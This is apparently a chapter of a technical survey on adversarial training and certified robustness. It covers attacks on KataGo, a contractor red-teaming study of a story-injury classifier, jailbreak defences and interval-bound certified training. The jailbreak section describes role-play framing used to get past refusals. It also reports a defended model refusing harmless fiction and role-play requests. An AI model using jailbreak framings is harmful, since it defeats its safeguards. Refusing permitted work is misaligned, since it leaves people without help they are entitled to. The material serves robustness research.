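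They also tried two other defences. The first was nine rounds of alternating training, in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. A ring can stretch across much of the board, so this might have helped.

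None of the defences withstood a newly trained attacker. A GPU-day in the table is one day of computation on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor, and each attacker's total includes the training of any earlier attacker it started from.

| Program attacked | Attack | Attacker's win rate (positions searched per move) | Attacker's training, GPU-days | Share of the program's own training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
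| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Cyclic | 97% (4,096) | 2,223 | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 47% (4,096) | 3,378 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 4,476 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% (512) | 1,865 | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 3,671 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, final attacker | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 7,337 | 26% |
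| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, separate attacker | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 1,401 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% (65,536) | 2,632 | 467% |

Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman when it searches 64 positions per move, so even the lowest search level in the table is well above human strength.

All but one of these attacks capture a ring. They differ in the ring's size and position and in the shape of the stones inside it. These variations hardly matter to a human player, because the right response is always to capture the inner group. The retrained networks learned to handle the variations they had seen but did not generalise reliably to others. One likely reason is that rings are rare in self-play, so the networks have few chances to learn the general rule.

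The exception is the "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones when it needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. More search weakens this attack more than it weakens the cyclic ones. Training on cyclic positions did not protect KataGo from the gift attack, but this does not show that the training caused the weakness, which may have existed before.

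The nine rounds provide better evidence on whether retraining creates new faults. Each new attacker could generally beat the earlier versions of KataGo as well as the one it had trained against, so the earlier versions already had the weakness and retraining had failed to remove it. When it searched at least 16 positions per move, each new KataGo could generally beat all the earlier attackers, so retraining had preserved its defenses against them.

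Alternating training made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. When both searched 4,096 positions per move, the network from before the nine rounds beat the final one in 66% of games. Tseng and colleagues accepted some loss of strength when they included so many games against an attacker. Go does not require this tradeoff, because a perfect player would be both strong and impossible to exploit.

The vision transformer is weaker than KataGo, but it plays at about the level of top professionals when it searches 32,768 positions per move. Even the original attacker, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games when the transformer searched 512 positions per move. The convolutional network is therefore not the cause of the weakness. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents a hybrid of the two designs, which Tseng and colleagues describe as more robust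 but still vulnerable.

### What an attack costs

If no defence stops every attack, a defender can still try to make attacks expensive. Tseng and colleagues define the robustness of a program $\pi$ as the least computation that is enough to train an attacker against it:

$$R_p(\pi) = \min \{\, \mathrm{cost}(T) : \text{the attacker trained by } T \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least a share } 1-p \text{ of games} \,\}.$$

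Here $T$ is a training procedure, and the attacker may use no more computation per move than $\pi$ does. With $p = 0.5$, the attack needs at most as much training computation as $\pi$ did, because an equally good player wins half its games. If the attacker has a copy of the weights, no training is needed. The measure is therefore informative only when the weights are secret and the attack takes much less computation than training $\pi$.

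Attacks can set an upper limit on this minimum but never a lower one, even when they fail. The final attacker from the nine rounds won 59% of games against KataGo as it stood after those rounds, with KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. The separately trained attacker stopped improving at a win rate of 4% under the same conditions, and on that evidence alone KataGo would have seemed robust at this level of search.

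Retraining did increase the compute needed for strong attacks. The original attacker won 97% of games at 4,096 positions per move after 2,223 GPU-days of training, while the final attacker won 59% after 7,337. Two attackers trained separately against the nine-round network learned to beat it at 512 positions per move but made little progress at higher search levels. The original attack, by contrast, had carried over quickly from low search levels to high ones.

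At low search levels, however, the nine-round network was no harder to attack. After 500 GPU-days, the separate attacker was winning more than 60% of games at 256 positions per move. The original attacker had taken longer to learn to exploit the undefended KataGo.

The totals also overstate the compute needed by someone who already has an earlier attacker. The attacker that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days to train, but 3,378 of those went into its predecessor. Adapting the predecessor took the other 293, or 0.7% of the 41,511 GPU-days spent training KataGo. By then, KataGo's developer had added positions from two of Tseng and colleagues' previous attacks to its training.

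Defending against a known attack also takes little computation. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to beat them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. The obstacle is finding attacks that are varied enough with a reasonable amount of computation.

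### Other programs with adaptive attackers

Training against a population of opponents instead of a single one can add variety. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests two such methods, league training and policy-space response oracles (PSRO), in the fighting game Street Fighter. The methods made the players harder to exploit, but a new attacker trained against each player still learned to win more than half of its fights. People also beat the players fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and kicking low at the right moment.

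*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds the same pattern outside games. A quantum error-correction decoder is a program that infers from measurements which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. An attacker learned where to disturb the input of a neural decoder and succeeded 91.2% of the time. Retraining the decoder cut this to 16.2%, but also lowered its accuracy on undisturbed inputs from about 96% to 94.5%. Successful attacks at the old weak point fell by 96%, but a new attacker found another weakness in a different part of the input.

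### Filtering violence out of stories

An early experiment with language models measured how much human working time an attack required. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used one language model to continue short pieces of fan fiction and trained a second, with 304 million parameters, to reject any continuation in which a character is injured. A counterexample was a continuation containing an injury that the second model failed to reject.

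Contractors wrote counterexamples by hand, and another language model paraphrased them. For the last round, the contractors also had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the filter and suggested replacements. The researchers trained four filters, each with one more kind of counterexample than the one before. All four had the same number of training examples, so dataset size cannot explain the differences between them.

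| | Original filter | Final filter |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a counterexample without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time to find a counterexample with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary test data | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless examples rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Retraining thus roughly doubled the time needed for an attack, although the tool offset much of this gain. Someone with the tool needed 26 minutes against the final filter, only slightly longer than someone without it had needed against the original. Counterexamples to the final filter also worked nearly as well on the earlier filters. As in Go, most of the remaining faults seem to have existed before retraining.

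The filter rejected about a quarter of harmless examples because Ziegler and colleagues set it to reject any text to which it gave more than roughly a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. Such a cautious threshold does little harm in this task because the first model can write another continuation.

Writing as dmz (2022), Ziegler later judged the project more harshly in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, reporting that retraining had not lowered the failure rate on ordinary text and that the team could still find blatant failures. One example, in which a character dies suddenly and gruesomely after a peaceful opening, took about 40 minutes to construct with the tool.

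The filter had not learned the known counterexamples properly. At a threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of held-out examples written with the tool as harmless, though about two-thirds of them contained an injury. The synthesis loop for ordinary programs moves on only once a candidate is right on every known counterexample. The researchers instead relied on the cautious threshold, and the model may have been too small to do better.

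Ziegler also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the filter recognising the style of the attacks. Many contractors had found a simple trick and used it repeatedly, and the team updated the filter only once while collecting examples with the tool. More frequent updates would have stopped these tricks from working and pushed the contractors to find others. The contractors also wrote mostly borderline cases, because their instructions rewarded low scores from the filter rather than obvious injuries. The filter had trained on few examples like the blatant failures that remained.

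### Jailbreaks and harmless requests

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request it has been trained to refuse. *CHASE* (2026) criticises earlier defences for typically using the same family of attacks in training and testing. Its method uses reinforcement learning to discover attacks instead of filling in fixed templates, then trains the defended model on those attacks. The paper reports that this protects more broadly than training on templates, including against attack families not used in training. Greater variety in the training attacks therefore seems to help, as Tseng and colleagues expect it to in Go. But other existing attacks are an easier test than an attacker trained against the finished model, and every Go defence failed the harder test.

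The defended model also refuses some harmless requests. *CHASE* tests it on XSTest, a collection of safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, and the model is especially likely to refuse those that involve fiction, role-play or games. Many jailbreaks use the same framings. In one analysis that the paper cites, 98% of jailbreaks collected from the internet involved some form of pretending, and 90% involved role-play.

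Such refusals can arise when attacks are much more common in the training data than in use. Suppose that 90% of attacks and 5% of harmless requests involve role-play. If half the training examples are attacks, about 95% of the role-play requests in training are attacks, so refusing them is usually right. If only one request in a thousand is an attack once the model is in use, only about 2% of role-play requests are attacks. Refusing all role-play would then block about 55 harmless requests for every attack it stopped.

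This resembles the bias Huang and colleagues warned about in 2018, since the model makes new mistakes on inputs similar to its training counterexamples. *CHASE* presents the refusals as an acceptable tradeoff because they cover the framings that attackers use most. Whether they are acceptable depends on what the model is for. A novelist who is refused help with a crime scene cannot get another continuation, as was possible with the story filter.

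Another approach, latent adversarial training, trains a model on changes to its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Tseng and colleagues suggest using it to find failures faster. An attack can adjust activations smoothly by following a gradient, but it can only replace words whole. However, there may be no text that produces the altered activations. The failure is then a spurious counterexample, and training on it could make the model refuse more without preventing any real attack.

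### Searching without a specification or a verifier

As with the image classifiers, retraining in these cases removed known failures much more reliably than it stopped new attacks. But local robustness in an image classifier has a formal specification, and a verifier can prove that a small enough network meets it. The rules of Go determine who has won, but nobody can compute the right move in every position. Tseng and colleagues therefore use an informal standard, that the program should not make a losing mistake that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. For the story filter, two contractors judged each test example, and a third decided if they disagreed. What counts as a counterexample in such a task is partly a matter of opinion, and an attacker can exploit the borderline cases.

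Without a verifier, training stops when the search for failures stops, even if some remain. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible states, so repeatedly finding failures and retraining on them would eventually end if the network never repeated a mistake, but not in any practical amount of time. Texts have no fixed maximum length, so the same process may never end for a language model.

Random testing cannot replace a proof when failures are rare. The four story filters each missed only two or three injuries in 100,033 ordinary examples, which is too few to show which filter was best. At that rate, a filter that checked 100 million continuations would miss about 2,000 to 3,000 injuries.

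A defender can also keep updating a program after release. The Go attackers could practise without limit against a fixed version of the program, which is realistic for downloaded software but less so for an online service. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that change while an attacker is still learning. To use them, the operator would need to detect the attack early and retrain the program faster than the attacker can adapt.

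## Training on whole regions instead of single examples

Training on a list of failures, however long, leaves gaps where a new attack can succeed. If the specification covers a region such as a box, a program can instead compute an upper bound on how badly the network violates it anywhere in the box, and gradient descent can then lower that bound. Researchers call this certified training. AdvRepair trains its small patches in much the same way, but certified training usually trains all of a network's weights from the start.

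### Passing a box through a network

The simplest way to compute such a limit is interval bound propagation (IBP), which keeps a lower and an upper limit for every neuron and computes each layer's limits from the previous layer's. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) used IBP to train image classifiers in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*.

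For a linear layer, it describes the incoming box by its centre $\mu$ and its radius $r$, which is half the box's width in each direction. An output is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. Each input then adds its radius times the size of its weight, so the new centre and radius are

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

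where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases when its input grows, so limits $l$ and $u$ before it become $\max(0, l)$ and $\max(0, u)$ after it. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *ART*, give an example with two hidden neurons. A car's warning system reads the speed $v$ at which an object approaches and its direction $\theta$, then scores two actions:

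$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(v + 0.5\theta), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(v - \theta), \quad y_{\text{report}} = h_1 - h_2, \quad y_{\text{ignore}} = 0.5h_1 + h_2.$$

For any object in front of the car that is not moving away, "report" must score higher. The input set is the box with $v$ between 0 and 5 and $\theta$ between 0.5 and 2.5, so its centre is (2.5, 1.5) and its radius is (2.5, 1). Before its ReLU, the first neuron has centre $2.5 + 0.75 = 3.25$ and radius $2.5 + 0.5 = 3$. The second has centre 1 and radius 3.5. The limits are then:

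| Value | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron, before and after ReLU | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| Second neuron before ReLU | −2.5 | 4.5 |
| Second neuron after ReLU | 0 | 4.5 |
| Score of "report" | −4.25 | 6.25 |
| Score of "ignore" | 0.125 | 7.625 |

Under these limits, "ignore" can lead by at most $7.625 + 4.25 = 11.875$. The largest lead any input produces is only 6.375, at $v = 5$ and $\theta = 0.5$. IBP overestimates the lead because it combines the lowest score for "report" with the highest for "ignore", which would require $h_1$ to be 0.25 and 6.25 at once. Gowal and colleagues avoid part of this error by subtracting the scores before computing limits. The lead is $-0.5h_1 + 2h_2$, which gives a limit of 8.875.

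### How the bound enters the loss

To train with these limits, Gowal and colleagues build a vector $\hat z$ of pessimistic scores, in which the correct class has its lower limit and every other class its upper limit. The loss is

$$L = \kappa\,\ell(\mathrm{net}_\theta(x), c) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z, c).$$

The first term measures how well the network fits the unaltered input, and the second measures the bound. With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1 + e^d)$, where $d$ is the lead of the wrong class. For the warning system it has these values:

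| Where the loss is computed | Lead of "ignore" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One counterexample, $v = 4$ and $\theta = 1$ | 3.75 | 3.77 |
| The worst input in the box | 6.375 | 6.38 |
| IBP limits for the whole box | 11.875 | 11.88 |

Adversarial training can underestimate the worst-case loss because an attack may miss the worst input. Certified training with interval bound propagation (IBP) uses an upper bound on that loss. If training pushes the upper bound on the lead over "report" below zero, this proves that "report" wins everywhere in the box.

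Computing the limits takes only additions, multiplications, absolute values and ReLUs, so gradient descent can lower them like any other loss. Training is unstable if it starts with the full box. Gowal and colleagues therefore start with a box of radius zero and $\kappa = 1$, which is ordinary training, then slowly enlarge the box and lower $\kappa$ to 1/2.

### Why loose bounds cost accuracy

A loose bound penalises networks that already satisfy the specification. The output of the earlier network, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, must not exceed 1 for $x$ between −1 and 1. The network meets this requirement, but IBP gives an upper bound of 2, so training keeps changing the weights. Halving both outgoing weights lowers the bound to 1, but it also lowers the output at $x = 1$ to 0.5, although the original output of 1 was correct and allowed.

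These errors accumulate in deep networks. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found that most linear layers multiply a box's radius by between 10 and 100. ReLUs shrink it, but usually by much less. To keep the final box small, IBP training makes the network less sensitive to its inputs, including to details that help it recognise images. It also switches neurons off. In a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with IBP, 26% of ReLUs were active on a typical image, compared with 37% after adversarial training.

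The same pressure also makes the network easy to verify. With changes of up to 2/255, IBP could not determine the state of 65.5% of the ReLUs in the adversarially trained network, but only 1.2% in the one trained with IBP. A branch-and-bound verifier has to split on undetermined ReLUs, so this explains much of the difference in verification time.

Tighter bounds often make training worse, although they ought to reduce the loss of accuracy. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) retrained the main methods under equal conditions. CROWN-IBP, which tightens the final bounds, certified slightly more CIFAR-10 images than IBP for changes of up to 2/255, but fewer for changes of up to 8/255 (32.6% against 35.3%). The paper cites earlier explanations that tighter bounds make the loss jump and change abruptly, which gradient descent handles badly. With IBP, the network can adapt until even the loose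 bounds are nearly exact.

### Combining points with regions

Later methods use bounds only where they are most useful and rely on attacks for the rest. Balunović and Vechev's COLT (2020) divides the network in two. As *TAPS* (2023) describes it, COLT encloses everything the first part can produce in a flat-sided shape that is more precise than a box. It then attacks the second part by searching within this shape, and trains on the points it finds.

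Such a point may be a spurious counterexample, meaning that no image in the box produces those internal values. Training on it is still useful, because a verifier with the same bounds would fail there too. In COLT, the gradient does not pass from these points back to the bounds, so the first part does not learn from them to make its shape smaller. TAPS does pass the gradient back, and it uses IBP boxes for the first part. The bounds overestimate the worst case and the attack underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel.

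Müller and colleagues instead shrink the box at the input. Their method, SABR, runs PGD to find a bad point, then places a small box around it, shifting it if necessary to keep it inside the original box. IBP processes only this small box. In the warning example, an attack would find $v = 5$ and $\theta = 0.5$. A box one tenth as wide in each direction would have $v$ from 4.5 to 5 and $\theta$ from 0.5 to 0.7. It gives a limit of 6.925 on the lead, much closer to the true 6.375 than the original 11.875.

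The small box may not contain the worst input, so a low SABR loss doesn't guarantee robustness across the full box, and a separate verifier has to check the finished network. As Müller and colleagues shrank the boxes used in training, IBP certified fewer images, but a branch-and-bound verifier at first certified more because the networks were more accurate. Below a certain box size, that verifier also certified fewer. Better verifiers therefore allowed training with less restrictive bounds.

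MTL-IBP, from 2024, simply mixes the two losses:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{PGD}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

Two methods from 2026 add a second network, a "teacher" that has already undergone adversarial training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-Dist, which trains the new network to have internal features similar to the teacher's. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which trains the new network to match the probabilities that the teacher gives each class. The new network is given an attacked image, while the teacher is given the original. AD-CERT also adds the IBP loss, but a small weight on it is enough. Melis and colleagues varied this weight between 0.0005 and 0.05 on the TinyImageNet dataset, and found that lowering it raised accuracy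 with and without an attack. The share of certified images also rose at first, but then fell sharply.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10. All the networks share a seven-layer convolutional design, which reaches 91.3% accuracy after ordinary training. EDAC is a newer form of adversarial training. The CC-Dist figures come from De Palma, the AD-CERT figures from Melis and colleagues, and the rest from Mao and colleagues. "Certified" means the share of test images for which a verifier proved that the network gives the correct label under every change within the limit.

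| Training | Changes up to | No attack | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| EDAC | 2/255 | 89.2% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 77.9% | 65.6% | 63.6% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| CC-Dist | 2/255 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 78.7% | 35.9% | about 0% |
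| EDAC | 8/255 | 79.0% | 42.5% | about 0% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.5% | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.7% | 36.1% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |
| CC-Dist | 8/255 | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

Accuracy under attack counts the images on which an attack found no counterexample, so true robustness can be lower but not higher. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) notes that it may be much lower. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight that a small network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten starting points. An exhaustive search found a change of the same size that made the network classify it as a two.

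Certified accuracy counts only images proven robust, so true robustness is at least as high. For AD-CERT at 8/255, it is between 35.8% and 36.7%. For the PGD network, it could be anywhere from nearly zero to 35.9%, though zero is unrealistic because the verifier usually runs out of time without finding a counterexample. Mao and colleagues tried only ten images per adversarially trained network, for up to 1,000 seconds each, and certified none. De Palma tried 500 images on similar networks, for up to ten minutes each, and certified 1.2% at 2/255 and none at 8/255.

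The leading RobustBench network reaches 73.7% accuracy under attack at 8/255, about twice AD-CERT's certified accuracy, but it is much larger and was trained on far more images. On the small network in the table, EDAC reaches only 42.5% under attack, about six points more than AD-CERT. Certification lowers ordinary accuracy much more, leaving AD-CERT 25 points below EDAC.

At this limit, certified accuracy has also improved slowly. Gowal and colleagues reported 32.0% in 2018, less than four points below AD-CERT. SortNet does better, with 40.4% certified accuracy and 54.8% accuracy without an attack. Its architecture ensures that no output can change by more than the largest change to a pixel, but Müller and colleagues point out that this protects against only one type of change at a time. On easier tasks, almost no accuracy is lost. For handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.1, AD-CERT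 is 99.3% accurate and certified on 98.5% of images.

### Splitting the regions that fail

For a safety rule about a whole range of inputs, a single box may be too large to bound usefully. ART, which stands for "Abstraction Refinement-Guided Training", therefore splits boxes during training:

1. It bounds how far the outputs in each box can be from the allowed ones, and adds these bounds to the ordinary loss on the training data.
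2. If all the bounds are zero and accuracy is good enough, it stops.
3. Otherwise it takes a gradient step to reduce the total loss.
4. It halves the boxes with the largest bounds, up to 200 at a time, each along the input that seems to contribute most to the bound.

In the warning example, halving the range of both inputs gives four boxes, in which "ignore" can lead by at most 9.125, 6.875, 5.375 and 3.125. Every input lies in one of these boxes, so the lead can never exceed 9.125, and the original limit of 11.875 was too high. Lin and colleagues report that ART produced a provably safe network after 11 rounds and 76 boxes.

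A box can fail verification because the network is wrong there or because the bound is too loose. CEGAR has to replay a counterexample to distinguish the two cases. ART addresses both at once, without using a single point to represent the region. Its gradient step reduces real violations, and splitting the box reduces spurious ones.

Lin and colleagues tested ART on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, using tighter bounds than IBP. They sampled 10,000 training points and 5,000 test points, and again measured accuracy as agreement with the original network.

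| Original networks | Splits boxes | Proved safe | Mean accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 that broke a rule | Yes | 100% | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| 36 that broke a rule | No | 94.4% | 94.5% | 87.9% |
| 9 that broke none | Yes | 100% | 96.3% | 93.8% |
| 9 that broke none | No | 88.9% | 94.3% | 86.3% |

Splitting improved safety and accuracy, and raised the average training time only from 58 to 69 seconds. The nine safe networks are the better test of side effects because they needed no correction, and ART still changed almost 4% of their advice on average. In its own ACAS Xu tests, SpecRepair usually stayed closer to the original networks but failed to repair some of them. The tests differ, so this comparison is rough, but region training seems to reach a proof more reliably and preserve existing behaviour less well.

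Lin and colleagues also trained eight networks on counterexamples from a verifier, or on points sampled from the rules' input sets. Both approaches usually failed to make the networks safe, and the team concluded that training on counterexamples is difficult. SpecRepair's later successes suggest that the failures were partly due to the team's particular training loop.

ART can also get stuck. On a network that predicts collisions between two vehicles, it proved 481 of 500 properties with splitting and 420 without. The original network satisfied 328. Accuracy fell from 99.9% for the original network to 96.8% with splitting and 86.3% without.

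This approach suits networks with few inputs. Halving every input range once gives 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network but $2^{3072}$ for a CIFAR-10 image. Image classifiers are therefore trained on one box per image, and the verifier does any splitting afterwards, usually on ReLU states.

### Inputs outside the regions

A single adversarial example can secure only a vanishingly small part of an image's box, whereas a verifier's proof that the box is safe covers every point in it, without assuming that the network generalises from one point to another. Proven regions are therefore free of the bias towards places where a particular attack finds failures.

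Training on regions can still give some parts of the input space too much weight. ART's loss adds up the bounds of its boxes, so splitting a failing box turns one term into two. Areas that are hard to verify can therefore keep gaining weight until ART proves them safe. Müller and colleagues note that in certified training of classifiers, the images with the largest possible violations dominate the loss. Neither method bounds the network's behaviour outside its regions, where only the ordinary training data constrain it.

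For image classifiers, the regions are also tiny and surround only the training images. A new photograph of a cat normally lies far outside all of them, so the network's robustness around it depends on generalisation, as it does after adversarial training. At 8/255, even AD-CERT leaves 64% of CIFAR-10 test images without a proof. An engineer can run the verifier on a new image, but without the correct label, it can prove only that the network gives the whole box the same label, which may be wrong.

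The unproven images tend to be the same ones across training methods. Mao and colleagues trained digit classifiers with six certified methods and counted how many methods succeeded on each of 10,000 test images. With changes of up to 0.3, all six failed on 452 images, whereas almost none would be expected if the methods failed independently. They found the same pattern with other datasets and network designs, and suggest that some images are inherently harder. The differences between classes after adversarial training similarly persist across methods.

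Certified training can help or hurt a network's accuracy under changes that the specification leaves out. Mao and colleagues tested the digit classifiers on 15 kinds of corruption absent from their training data. Certified training helped greatly when the digits were reduced to their edges, but adversarial training did better than certified training when stripes covered the digits. Both did worse than ordinary training when the brightness changed.

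ART takes its regions from the safety rules, so they do not depend on training images. A rule about an intruder straight ahead covers every position and speed within its limits, including combinations never recorded in flight. It does not cover an intruder approaching from behind, so ART's proof does not show whether training has made the advice worse in that case.
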